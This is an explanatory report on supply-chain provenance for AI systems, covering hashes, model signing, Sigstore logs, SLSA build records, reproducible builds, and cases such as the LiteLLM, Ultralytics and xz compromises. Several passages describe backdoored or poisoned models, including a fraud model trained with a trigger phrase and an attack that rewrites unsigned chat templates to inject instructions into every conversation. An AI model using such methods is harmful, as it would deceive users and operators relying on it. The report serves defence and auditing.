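# Provenance checks for AI hardware, firmware and model weights: what reproducible builds and signed baselines can and cannot establish

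## What can be claimed about a chip, a firmware image or a model file

Provenance checks test what a supplier says about AI equipment or software, such as who made a chip, which firmware runs on it, or where a model's weights (the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine its answers) came from. Buyers and auditors use them, as do governments that license exports or run AI in sensitive work. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) reports that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, that carried code that ran on any machine that loaded them. A user who downloaded one of those files got exactly what the uploader had posted, so a check could confirm that the file was unaltered without showing whether it was safe to load.

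### From chip design to model file

An artefact is anything that one party in the supply chain hands to another and that the recipient can check, such as a chip, a firmware image, a program, a dataset or a model file. A single AI server contains many artefacts from companies that mostly cannot inspect one another's work.

NVIDIA designs graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, but owns no chip factories. According to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), outside suppliers take part in every phase of manufacture. Foundries such as TSMC and Samsung make the wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory. A packaging technique named CoWoS joins processor and memory on a common base, and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products. The suppliers also buy most of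 the raw materials. Server makers and system integrators then build the complete servers. Often a cloud company buys a server and rents it out, so the eventual user never touches the hardware.

Firmware, the software stored on a device that starts it and handles its lowest-level functions, runs first when a server is switched on. A server contains many separate pieces of firmware, for the GPUs, the main processor, the network cards, and the small controller that administrators use to manage the machine remotely. Each chip's vendor usually writes the firmware for that chip, the server maker assembles the set, and the data centre operator decides which updates to install. Drivers and NVIDIA's CUDA software come next. Above them are frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX, open-source libraries for training and running models, which depend on thousands of other packages.

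The model file arrives last and by a separate route, which *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues at Google, 2024) describes. A developer gathers and cleans data, often starts from someone else's trained model, trains it further, saves the weights as a checkpoint, perhaps shrinks them by quantisation (storing each number less precisely), and uploads the result to a hub. Each step produces a new artefact, and a fault or deliberate change at any step passes to whoever builds on the result.

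Few organisations can see their whole AI supply chain. In a survey for Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper from a British company and an Oxford cyber security centre, 78% of participants reported limited or partial visibility of theirs. The survey covered only 18 people from 13 organisations, so it is weak evidence.

### Digests and signatures

Most of the checks rest on two pieces of mathematics. The first, a cryptographic hash function, computes a short value of fixed length, called the digest, from a file of any length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a digest of 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The digest of the text "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter changes one byte, and the new digest begins 185f8db3, with no visible relation to the earlier value. Changing one byte anywhere in a hundred-gigabyte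 model file also changes its digest.

There are more possible files than digests, so some files must share a digest. Comparing digests is safe as long as nobody can find two such files. For SHA-256, the best general search needs about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, far beyond any computer, but researchers have found pairs for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1. A mismatch shows only that two files differ, not that someone attacked one of them, because a new timestamp changes the digest as completely as an attack does.

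A digital signature can show who vouched for a file. A digest alone cannot, because anyone can compute one, including an intruder who has just replaced the file. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, one of the standard schemes, suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7 and the file's digest is 4. The signer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, anyone can raise 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divide by 33 and confirm that the remainder is 4, the same as the digest. If someone changes the file so that its digest becomes 5, the check fails, and the forger would need the private key to compute a signature that passes. In this example, the forger could work out the private key by factoring the modulus, 33, into 3 and 11. Real RSA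 keys use moduli of more than 600 digits, which no known method can factor on existing computers.

A valid signature establishes that somebody with access to the private key signed the file's digest, but not whether that person was entitled to the key or had ever looked at the file.

### Six claims

Evidence about an artefact can support six claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

*Identity* means that the artefact consists of the same bytes as a reference copy. A shared name does not establish identity. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a quantised model often keeps its old label, such as "Llama-3 70B checkpoint", although its numerical behaviour has changed.

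*Origin* means that a particular key holder vouched for a file's bytes. Two people can confirm that their files are identical without either knowing where the files came from.

*Process* means that the artefact was made by stated steps on stated machinery. A vendor can sign a program that one of its engineers compiled on a laptop from unreviewed code. The claim about origin is then true, but the official process was not followed. The evidence for process is a build record, a signed statement of how the artefact was produced. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, such signed provenance covers how an artefact was made as well as what is in it, while a software bill of materials covers only the contents.

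A process claim is one party's account of how an output was made, and that party may be wrong or may have lost control of the machine. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor, a hidden function that acts only when a chosen trigger appears. The model still carries a valid chain of signed records. *Correspondence* means that the output follows from the stated inputs. A third party can check this without relying on anyone's account if it can repeat the work and compare digests. That is feasible for much ordinary software but rarely for model weights, because repeated training seldom produces identical bytes.

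*Running state* means that this machine is running the artefact now. A file can satisfy every earlier claim yet sit unused on a disk while a changed routing rule sends customers' requests to another model. This matters most to people who reach a model only over the internet, because they never have the file. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public changelog and no older version for customers to select.

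A claim about *behaviour* is that the artefact does what it should and nothing else. Checking that it does what it should requires a specification, which a chip usually has and a language model has only in outline. The claim that it does nothing else covers every possible input, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them.

A hypothetical case in which nobody in the chain of evidence lies shows most clearly how much claims about behaviour differ from the other claims. A bank downloads a model that screens payments for fraud. The model's training data contains millions of labelled examples, including a few thousand that a corrupt contractor marked as legitimate because they contained a certain phrase. The developer trains on them without suspecting anything.

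The bank computes the file's digest and it matches the published one, so identity holds. The developer's signature is genuine, so origin holds. The build record correctly lists the dataset, training program and machines, so process holds. Suppose, generously, that the developer made training exactly repeatable and an auditor who repeats it gets the same bytes. Correspondence then holds too, because the stated inputs included the poisoned examples. The bank's server accurately reports that it has loaded this file, so running state holds. The model still passes any payment that contains the trigger phrase. All the evidence is accurate, but none of it establishes how the model behaves. Plexal and GCSCC's case study of backdoors traces the same path, from a provider of training data through the model to the finished application.

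Chips are harder to compare with a baseline than firmware images or model files, because a chip can't be hashed as a whole and two good chips of the same design still differ physically. In practice, identifying a chip often means checking that it holds a particular secret key. This shows that the buyer is dealing with the device that has the key, but it doesn't show whether the device's circuits match the design.

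### What a check needs

Checking any claim requires an artefact, a reference to compare it with, a person or tool to compare them, and a root of trust. The root of trust is the component or key whose trustworthiness the check relies on but cannot test.

People forget the reference most easily, perhaps because a signed document looks complete without one. *Threats & mitigations*, part of the industry framework Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), gives a simple example. Someone builds a package on the proper build service, but from an unofficial copy of the source code. The service issues a signed build record that accurately names the unofficial copy. A recipient rejects the package only if they knew beforehand which source to expect.

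The party that makes the comparison may differ from the party that acts on the result. In remote attestation, a device sends a signed report on its own state. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, divides the work among three roles. An "Attester" produces evidence about itself, a "Verifier" appraises it, and a "Relying Party" decides whether to deal with the device. A buyer who lets the vendor run the Verifier must also assume that the vendor is honest.

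Every check has a root of trust, because verification has to stop at something that is not itself verified. A bank that verifies a developer's signature needs the developer's public key. If the bank got the key from the developer's website, it relies on its browser's check that the site was genuine, which ultimately depends on a list of keys that came with the computer. Adding signed records does not remove this dependence. Cesarano and Monperrus say that two leading frameworks for such records "relocate" the gap in verifying models from the artefact to the party that signs the record. This can still be worthwhile, because one well-guarded signing service is easier to monitor than ten thousand files.

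| Claim | What the checker examines | Reference | What the check takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The file | A digest obtained separately | The channel that delivered the digest |
| Origin | The file and its signature | The signer's public key | The link between key and name, and the signer's care of the private key |
| Process | The build record | The expected source, steps and settings | The service that wrote and signed the record |
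| Correspondence | The file and an independent rebuild | The published inputs and instructions | The tools used for the rebuild |
| Running state | The device's signed report | The vendor's list of expected digests | The key and start-up code inside the device |
| Behaviour | The chip or model in operation | A specification and a set of tests | That the tests cover the cases that matter |

### Four adversaries

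The value of a check also depends on who might be cheating, and above all on whether that party controls the root of trust.

An outsider, who has no position inside the vendor, can alter a delivery by replacing a download, swapping a board in transit or uploading a look-alike. Plexal and GCSCC recount that in 2022 attackers placed a malicious package named "torchtriton" on the public index of Python software, where it passed for a component of PyTorch and stole data from users' machines. Evidence of identity and origin works well against such attacks, provided that the recipient knows whose key to expect and the outsider cannot access that key.

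An insider has legitimate access to the vendor's code, build machinery or keys, so an insider's change can go out under a genuine signature. SLSA gives the example of an administrator who switches off the rule that protects the main code, inserts a change and switches the rule back on. Requiring a second person's approval and keeping logs that the administrator cannot edit makes this harder. SLSA does not currently address collusion between two employees, where one writes the bad change and the other approves it. Outsiders who gain an insider's access can do the same damage. In 2020, intruders got into SolarWinds' software update process, and customers received their code through the ordinary channel.

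Most of these checks offer little protection against a dishonest vendor, because the vendor holds the keys and writes the build records. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* defines the integrity of source code partly by whether it represents the producer's intent, so code that the producer meant to be harmful satisfies that part of the definition. The document states that SLSA's controls cannot directly mitigate this threat. It says a producer may still be trusted if many engaged outsiders read the code, or if the producer has a legal or reputational incentive to behave well. Closed firmware and unpublished chip designs have no such outside readers, so trust in them depends on the producer's incentives.

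A state that can compel a vendor reverses those incentives, because the law then requires the harmful act and may forbid the vendor to mention it. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to supply the FBI with a signed software file that would weaken the passcode protection of one iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped the case after getting into the phone by other means. Had Apple complied, the signature on that file would have been valid. A state can also target a single customer and leave everyone else's copies clean, so comparison with the public version can reveal the change only if the targeted customer makes it. It can also compel several companies in the supply chain at once, or take a place in the chain itself. The US licence of February 2026 that allows NVIDIA to sell small numbers of its H200 chips to certain customers in China requires the chips to be inspected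 in the United States before shipment. A Chinese buyer has to count that inspection as another point at which someone other than the vendor had access to the hardware, even though inspection is not tampering.

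## Signatures and signed build records

A supplier can sign a model's files to support a claim about their origin. It can also sign a record of how it produced them, which supports a claim about the process. An attacker may be able to fake one signature but not the other, so a buyer needs to know which signatures a supplier offers.

### Signing a model's files

A model usually arrives as a directory containing weights, settings and a tokenizer, the file that governs how text is split into the units the model processes. If a developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the weights of one release with the tokenizer of another, and every signature would still pass. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, therefore puts one signature over the whole set. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens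 and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, and *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains the procedure.

The signing tool computes a digest of every file and lists the names and digests in a manifest. The manifest has a fixed order and layout, so the same files always give the same manifest. The tool then signs the manifest and stores the result in a separate file, which leaves the model unchanged. A recipient's tool checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the digests from the files on disk and compares them with the list. Verification succeeds only if every digest matches.

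Suppose a developer publishes two weight files, a tokenizer and a chat template. The chat template is a short text file that arranges a user's messages and any standing instructions into the form the model expects. The manifest might read as follows, with invented digests cut to four characters.

| File | Digest in the signed manifest |
|---|---|
| weights-1 | 9a41 |
| weights-2 | c07e |
| tokenizer | 51bd |
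| chat-template | e8f2 |

An attacker replaces weights-2 with a file whose digest is 3d96. The signature on the manifest is still valid because the manifest hasn't changed, but the manifest lists c07e for that file, so the tool reports a mismatch. If the attacker also changes the manifest entry to 3d96, the digests match but the signature check fails.

Now suppose the developer left the chat template out of the manifest, leaving only three entries, and the attacker rewrites the template to add an instruction to every conversation. A verification tool that checks only the listed files reports success. A tool that compares the manifest with the whole directory reports the template as unlisted, but it would report the developer's own harmless template in the same way. CoSAI allows partial checks because some users need only part of a model, and suggests that a model hub could reject files that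 the manifest does not list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes it as common practice to sign only the weights or the packaged program and then keep editing templates and settings. The paper's attack exploits these unsigned changes. It would fail if the developer signed the entire bundle and the user verified it when running the model, but the paper says that open model hubs rarely work this way.

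Finally, a user takes the fully signed model and quantises it to fit a smaller GPU. This changes the stored weights and both weight digests, so verification fails. The tool reports the same mismatch as for the attacker's file. The user can sign a new manifest, but verification then succeeds under the user's name, not the developer's. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every such transformation needs new digests and a new signature. CoSAI recommends chaining the signatures, so that the new one refers back to the original model. The chain still relies on the user's claim that the new file came from the old one. Cesarano and Monperrus classify quantisation as a deterministic step of model production, so a sceptical buyer could repeat it and compare digests.

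These results hold only for the moment of the check. An operator who verifies a model at download and loads it a month later would miss any change an insider made to the file on disk in between. CoSAI advises verifying again just before loading, but that takes time. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a small model by current standards with about 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds. If the file stores four bytes per parameter, that is about 250 megabytes a second, and a one-terabyte model would take more than an hour at the same rate. Hashing several files in parallel shortens the wait. Gan and Ghodsi moved the hashing onto the GPU and measured speeds up to 269 times those of their CPU baseline, which would make it practical to check a model at every load.

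### Short-lived keys and a public log

A conventional signing key must be stored for years, and anyone who copies it can sign as its owner. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces it with a key that exists for minutes. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how this works for models.

When an engineer signs a model, the signing tool generates a new key pair. The engineer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, which issues a token identifying the engineer. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to the engineer's email address. The certificate expires after about ten minutes. The tool signs the manifest, sends the signature and certificate to a public log, and discards the private key. An automated training job can follow the same steps with a token that identifies the job instead of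 a person.

A recipient who checks the signature a year later will find an expired certificate, but the log entry shows that the signature already existed while the certificate was valid. The recipient also has to specify whose signature they expect, by giving the verification command both an identity and an identity provider. Without that, the check would be worthless, because anybody with an email account, including an attacker, can get a Sigstore certificate.

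Sigstore's log is a transparency log, a public record that the operator can add to but cannot alter or shorten without detection. The operator builds a Merkle tree by hashing every entry, then repeatedly hashing the resulting digests in pairs until a single digest, the root, remains. Someone who holds the root needs three more digests, one for each level of the tree, to confirm that a log of eight entries contains a particular entry. For a log of a billion entries, 30 are enough. If the operator changes an old entry, the root changes too, and anyone who kept an earlier root can show that the new log does not extend the old one.

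A vendor can still show different users different models when signatures are logged publicly, although Google claimed this was impossible when it announced version 1.0 of the signing library that implements this scheme. The log holds signatures and digests but no record of who received which file. A dishonest vendor, or an honest one under a secret court order, could sign a special version for one customer, log the signature and deliver the file, and the customer's check would pass. The vendor would have to explain the extra log entry only if somebody was watching the log and asked about it. The log's operator could also show different logs to different users, who would discover this only by comparing roots.

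The log gives the company a chance to notice when a rogue insider signs and releases a model in its name, but does not prevent the release. Sigstore's own description similarly overstates this protection, saying that the log helps with monitoring so that a rogue insider cannot release models as if the company had signed them.

Signers can also avoid the log, because OMS accepts ordinary private keys, self-signed certificates and certificates from a company's internal authority, none of which requires a public entry.

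### Who signs models today

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its catalogue of AI models and software, since March 2025. It signs each model just before publication. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could change a model between the end of training and its release, and a signature made at release would cover the changed version.

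The article illustrates NGC's "Signed" badge with a copy of Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained. The user checks the copy's signature against NVIDIA's certificate, so a valid result shows that NVIDIA vouches for this copy, but not that the weights are the ones Meta released. Following the article's instructions, the user downloads the certificate from NGC's own servers. An intruder who controlled those servers could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, so a cautious buyer would get the certificate from another source.

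Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, is at an earlier stage. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that its partners integrated OMS into Kaggle, but later calls the work an experiment and a prototype. In this design, the hub signs each model during upload in the name of the account that uploaded it, so authors don't have to do anything. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor is true if developers sign before they upload, but not here, because the hub itself confirms who the uploader is and obtains the certificate. An intruder with control of the hub could therefore sign in any user's name.

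Nobody appears to have published a count of OMS signatures on Hugging Face. The closest figure is from *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023), which found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%). Only two verified organisations had any such repositories. A commit signature covers a change to a repository, whereas an OMS signature covers a finished model, and the 2023 figure predates the OMS standard.

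Signatures also give no protection until someone checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how data centres load models onto servers, acknowledges that NVIDIA and others now sign but finds that checking signatures at download is still a manual step.

### What a build record adds

OMS does not cover how a model was produced. In its announcement, Google promises users a model they can trust, assuming nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. A build record is meant to provide evidence for such assumptions.

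The usual format is a statement defined by in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps of a supply chain. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) lists the statement's parts. The subject lists one or more artefacts with their digests. The predicate type identifies the kind of claim, and the predicate contains the claim itself. For a software package, the predicate might record the build service, the source repository, the exact version of the source, and the instructions and settings the service used. A signed wrapper holds the statement.

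OMS uses the same statement format and wrapper for its manifest, so a file signature and a build record can look alike from outside. The predicate type distinguishes them. A buyer who asks a supplier only for "signed in-toto statements" could receive either. Kainan and Hershman point out that even a correctly signed statement of the right type may be false or leave out something relevant.

A build record's trustworthiness depends on who could have forged it. The SLSA framework, introduced in the previous section, uses build levels to grade how hard records are to forge.

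| Build level | What the level requires | What it excludes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing | Any of the cases below |
| 1 | A build record exists | Honest mistakes, such as a release from the wrong source version | Anyone can forge the record, which need not carry a signature |
| 2 | A hosted service runs the build and signs the record | Changes to the package after the build, and packages from an engineer's laptop that pass as official | Someone who gets inside a build may reach the signing key or affect other builds |
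| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Forgery by the project's own staff or build scripts, and interference from other builds | Harmful source code, a harmful dependency, or an attack on the build service itself |

At level 1, the producer fills in the build record. At level 2, anyone relying on the record trusts the hosted service instead, and level 3 requires that service to resist tampering by its own customers.

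Google argued in 2023 that the same levels could apply to AI models, with training as the build and the training data as a dependency. The argument has had limited effect so far. Google recommended the existing build services only for training that needs no GPUs or similar chips, which excludes large language models. In 2025, CoSAI still described signed build records as an aim for future releases of the model-signing library. Buyers can often get build records for the software around a model, but they can usually expect at most a file signature for the weights.

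### Stolen keys, reused names and old versions

If a thief copies a developer's long-lived signing key and uses it to sign a model with altered weights, the model will pass verification until the developer discovers the theft and recipients stop accepting the key. With Sigstore, the developer has no long-lived key to steal, so the thief has to take over the developer's login or the automated job that signs. The resulting signature also passes verification, but it appears in the log, where the developer can see that they didn't make it.

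A build record helps here because a thief with the developer's key does not have the build service's key. A recipient who requires a level 2 record from the usual service, naming the usual source, would reject the thief's file. This check works only against an attacker who stays outside the build. The SolarWinds intruders inserted their code during the build, and SolarWinds signed the result itself, so short-lived keys would have made no difference. CoSAI nonetheless cites the attack as a case of leaked signing keys.

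Account names cause a different problem because they can be reused. If a laboratory closes its account on a model hub, a stranger might register the same name. If recipients had recorded the laboratory's public key, the stranger's uploads fail verification, because the stranger does not have the private key. If recipients check a Sigstore identity that consists only of a name, the uploads pass, because the certificate correctly records that this account signed the file. An expired web domain can have the same effect, since its next owner can recreate the old email addresses. A build record that identifies its source by repository name has the same weakness. Recipients can avoid the problem by checking an identifier that the stranger cannot re-register. For jobs that run on GitHub, Sigstore certificates also include permanent numbers for the repository and its owner, but a recipient has to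 know the right numbers and check them. A hub that signs on its users' behalf, as in the Kaggle prototype, would need to put a similar permanent number into its certificates.

Neither signatures nor signed build records stop a rollback. An attacker who controls a download site can withhold this month's release and deliver last year's, which has a flaw that the developer has since fixed. The old files' signature is valid and their build record is accurate. NVIDIA's article lists the version number among the optional details in OMS, so a signature need not tie the files to any version, and the attacker may be able to present the old files under the new label. To detect this, the recipient needs separate, recent evidence of which version is current. The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, provides this evidence in a signed list that expires after a short time, so a client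 that has received no fresh list can detect a problem even if every signature it holds is valid.

### LiteLLM and Ultralytics

Two attacks on Python packages illustrate these distinctions. LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets applications call many companies' AI models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on PyPI, the public index of Python software. They searched users' machines for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent what they found to the attacker.

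Cesarano and Monperrus use the LiteLLM incident as an example of a compromised build pipeline, which puts malicious code into its output and still emits valid signatures "because the artifact was produced by the legitimate build system". If that were what happened, a build record would not have helped, because it would have correctly named LiteLLM's own pipeline.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), instead trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that their pipeline ran. The pipeline fetched Trivy without pinning a version, and so picked up a compromised copy. Because all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, that copy could read long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that, on initial evidence, the attacker then bypassed the official workflow and uploaded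 the packages straight to PyPI. It also says the source code on GitHub was clean. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) likewise attributes the releases to an exposed upload token.

The evidence therefore favours a stolen credential. The attackers compromised the pipeline in the sense that a tool inside it leaked the token, but the pipeline does not seem to have built the bad packages. Some doubt remains because LiteLLM still described the incident as under active investigation at the end of March. It also wrote that stolen credentials gave access to the "publishing pipeline", which is harder to reconcile with a direct upload.

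On this reading, build records could have exposed the attack, because the poisoned versions would have lacked them. But a missing record is a warning only if earlier releases had one. With PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, a project's release workflow uploads files with a short-lived token. Users can then get a signed record of which workflow published a file. PyPI says LiteLLM adopted the system after the attack. Before that, the project published with a stored token, so a release without a record would have looked normal.

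A much simpler check, fixing the versions of dependencies, did protect some users. LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-to-run package of the program and everything it needs) did this and never fetched the poisoned versions. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations had no fixed version, so they took the newest one. It counted more than 119,000 downloads of the poisoned versions. LiteLLM says these were available for about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI's timeline shows 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. PyPI now recommends a rule against installing anything less than three days old, which would have kept the poisoned versions out on either figure.

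The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics used both of the routes that accounts of LiteLLM disagree about. Ultralytics makes widely used image-recognition software and had already adopted Trusted Publishers. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attackers released four bad versions in two rounds. For versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, they tampered with a cache of saved files that the project's build reused. The genuine workflow then built, signed and published the malicious packages, with valid records. PyPI's provenance signing had worked as designed, although Ultralytics's chief executive said that the attack had bypassed it, according to Socket, a security company. An engineer at Trail of Bits, which helped build the system, pointed to the valid records on the bad packages.

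The attackers uploaded versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 with an old token that nobody had revoked. Those versions had no publishing records and matched no activity in the source repository. Ultralytics's releases normally had records, so investigators could see at once that something was wrong. Installation tools did not detect the problem because they did not yet check a new release against its expected provenance.

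This case fits Cesarano and Monperrus's description of a compromised pipeline much better than LiteLLM does. It also shows that a record can be useful even when it does not stop an attack. Investigators learned from the records on 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 that the packages had come through the official workflow, so the malicious code must have entered through the source repository or during the build, which left far less to search. SLSA level 3 would also have addressed the cause, because it forbids one build from poisoning a cache that another uses. The records named the workflow that published the packages but did not establish that it met that standard.

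LiteLLM has partly addressed this by moving to Trusted Publishers, separating the steps of its pipeline, and signing its Docker images with a fixed key. It also compared its published Python releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the corresponding source code and found that they matched. This is a limited form of independent rebuilding, which the next section covers. The image signature would expose an intruder who can upload images but cannot access the key. If a future pipeline stored the key with the upload credentials, an attacker who compromised one tool could steal both.

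The same questions apply to each of an AI system's many components. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects with documented production use, covering every role from data collection to serving a model. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. With indirect dependencies included, the stack contains 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code, of which 82.6 million belong to the 48 projects. An operator who carefully chose all 48 would still be running nearly four times as much code from dependencies they had not chosen.

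The true number is higher because the count leaves out indirect dependencies for C and C++ projects. It also includes only the packages that projects declare, and they often don't declare tools that run only in a build pipeline, such as Trivy at LiteLLM. An operator could have demanded a signed record for every package LiteLLM declared and still had no evidence about Trivy, which leaked the upload token.

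## Reproducible builds

An outsider who can repeat a build and get the same bytes doesn't have to rely on the producer's build record. The Reproducible Builds project's *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the specified outputs bit for bit. The environment includes the compiler (which translates source code into instructions a processor can run), the libraries the build uses, and any settings that affect the result.

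The software's developers or distributors decide which details of the build environment matter and which outputs must match between builds. A vendor could therefore truthfully call a product reproducible after leaving its one closed-source library out of the specified outputs, so a buyer should ask which outputs were specified.

### Why two builds differ

Most mismatches have ordinary causes. Many tools write the current date and time into their output, so building the same source a minute later gives a different file. Some build scripts process files in the order they are listed on disk, which can differ between machines. A program may contain the path of the folder it was built in, for use in error messages, so building it in another folder changes the file. If several jobs run in parallel and the output depends on which finishes first, even one machine can produce different results. A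 build that fetches the newest version of a library may get a different one next month. LiteLLM's pipeline picked up the compromised copy of Trivy because it also fetched the newest version.

*Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) is a talk about Debian, a large free operating system based on Linux. Its list of obstacles to reproducible builds names timestamps six times before build paths. *SoK* (2025), a review of reproducibility in scripting languages, cites interviews in which developers named timestamps, build paths and randomness as the most pressing obstacles. Most of these have standard fixes. The builder can take the date from the last change to the source instead of the clock, sort every list of files, and specify the exact version of every dependency.

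### Comparing two builds

Suppose a vendor publishes an inference server, a program that runs a model and answers requests. The vendor also publishes the source code, the build instructions, the exact compiler version and the server's digest, which begins b60c. An auditor follows the instructions on her own machine and gets a server whose digest begins 19fe.

The auditor compares the two files with diffoscope, a tool that unpacks files and locates the differences inside them. The files have different build dates and a different order of entries in an archive. The vendor changes its build instructions to take the date from the source and sort the entries, then builds again and publishes the new hash, 52aa. The auditor repeats the build and also gets 52aa.

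The match between the two files supports the claim that the vendor built its file from this source, with this compiler and these instructions. An intruder who inserted code on the vendor's build server, as happened at SolarWinds, would have changed the vendor's file but not the auditor's. But a backdoor in the source would have appeared in both files, and they would still have matched.

The earlier mismatch was not evidence of an attack, but it didn't rule one out. Until the auditor had accounted for every difference, one of them could have been a backdoor, even though another was just the build date. GNU's *Reproducible Builds* warns that showing a difference is harmless can take considerable work. Having more rebuilders helps to locate the fault. If four of them agree with one another but not with the vendor, the vendor's build needs investigating. When only one rebuilder disagrees with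 everybody else, the cause is more likely to be its machine.

### How much software rebuilds today

Debian records the environment of each original build, and a service at reproduce.debian.net uses those records to rebuild the packages Debian distributes. In May 2026, Levsen reported that on amd64, the usual PC and server architecture, the rebuilds matched for 97.2% of packages in forky, the next release, and 95.6% in trixie, the current stable one. For trixie's security updates, the figure was 82.7%. Just 15 source packages caused those failures, so the percentage could change quickly, but administrators have the least time to examine these updates before installing them. Reproducible Builds also runs tests that deliberately vary the build environment, and 95.4% of forky's packages came out identical in those tests.

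Debian now partly enforces reproducibility. Gevers (2026) announced in May, in *bits from the release team*, that Debian's software had begun to keep some packages out of "testing", the collection that becomes the next release. It blocks new packages that the service cannot reproduce and existing packages that have stopped being reproducible. Gevers added in a follow-up that maintainers could request exceptions. Packages already in testing that have never been reproducible can stay for now.

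Builds can also stop being reproducible over time. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study by Nanni, Malka and colleagues of F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps. The researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid published between 2018 and 2026 and confirmed as reproducible at the time. They built 83%, and 94% of those still matched the published versions, so an auditor could verify about 78% today. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed builds. A buyer who may need to investigate a program years later should therefore keep copies of its dependencies as well as its source.

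The figures are much worse for Python packages, which make up a large part of the AI software stack. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) took 12,180 popular releases from PyPI and excluded 1,731 that contained compiled components, because neither of the two rebuilding tools they tested handles those. Of the remaining 10,449, Oracle's macaron built 68.0% and Google's oss-rebuild 56.5%. Only 15.4% of macaron's rebuilds and 19.1% of oss-rebuild's were identical to the published packages. If failed builds are counted, each tool reproduced about one release in ten. Oss-rebuild failed to build LiteLLM 1.83.13 because it did not support that version's build tool, and macaron failed to build a pre-release of LiteLLM 1.84.0 because it could not obtain a dependency.

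Most of the variation that Dietrich and White found was in metadata. A Python package records the tool that built it, often with a version number, and lists the digests of its own files. Rebuilding with a slightly newer tool changes that record and therefore the list of digests, so the package as a whole no longer matches. Dietrich and White wrote a program, daleq4py, that compares packages while ignoring such differences, as well as comments and formatting in the code. Among rebuilds whose source matched the published package, it classified 60.2% of macaron's and 78.9% of oss-rebuild's as equivalent to the original. This recovers many useful results, but anyone who accepts them also relies on the program's rules. An attacker who found a harmful change that the rules ignore would pass this check, though a comparison of digests would detect the change.

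### The source: the xz backdoor

Even if every rebuilder's digest matches the vendor's, a user who concludes that nobody has tampered with the program is also assuming that the source code is sound, that the compiler translates it faithfully, that the rebuilders have not all failed together, and that the user received the same file the rebuilders tested.

The attack on xz, a compression program included in most Linux systems, shows what happens when the source is bad. Over about three years, someone using the name Jia Tan won the trust of the program's maintainer, gained the right to publish releases, and put a backdoor into versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The backdoor was meant to let the holder of a particular key run commands on affected machines through SSH, the standard program for remote logins. Freund (2024) disclosed it in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*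 after noticing that logins had become slow. He measured a failed login at 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. By then, the bad versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux distributions.

Most of the xz backdoor's code was in the public repository, disguised as test data. The build instructions that added it to the program were only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that Jia Tan prepared and signed. Many distributions built xz from those archives.

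An ordinary rebuild would not have revealed the backdoor, because rebuilding the same archive in Debian's build environment would have produced the same backdoored program with a matching digest. Building from the repository instead would have left out the triggering instructions and produced a clean program with a different digest.

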